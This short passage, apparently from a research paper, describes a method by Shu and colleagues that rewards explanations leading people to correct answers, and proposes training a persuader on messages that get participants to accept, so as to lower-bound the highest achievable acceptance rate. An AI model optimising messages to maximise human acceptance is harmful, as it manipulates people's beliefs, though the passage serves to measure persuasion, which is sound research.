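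Shu and colleagues rewarded explanations that led people to the right answer. Their method could also be used to estimate the highest acceptance rate a sender could achieve with real participants. Rewarding messages that lead people to accept would train a persuader for this particular audience, and its acceptance rate with new participants would be a lower bound on that highest rate. The bound would hold without any assumption about how people update their beliefs.
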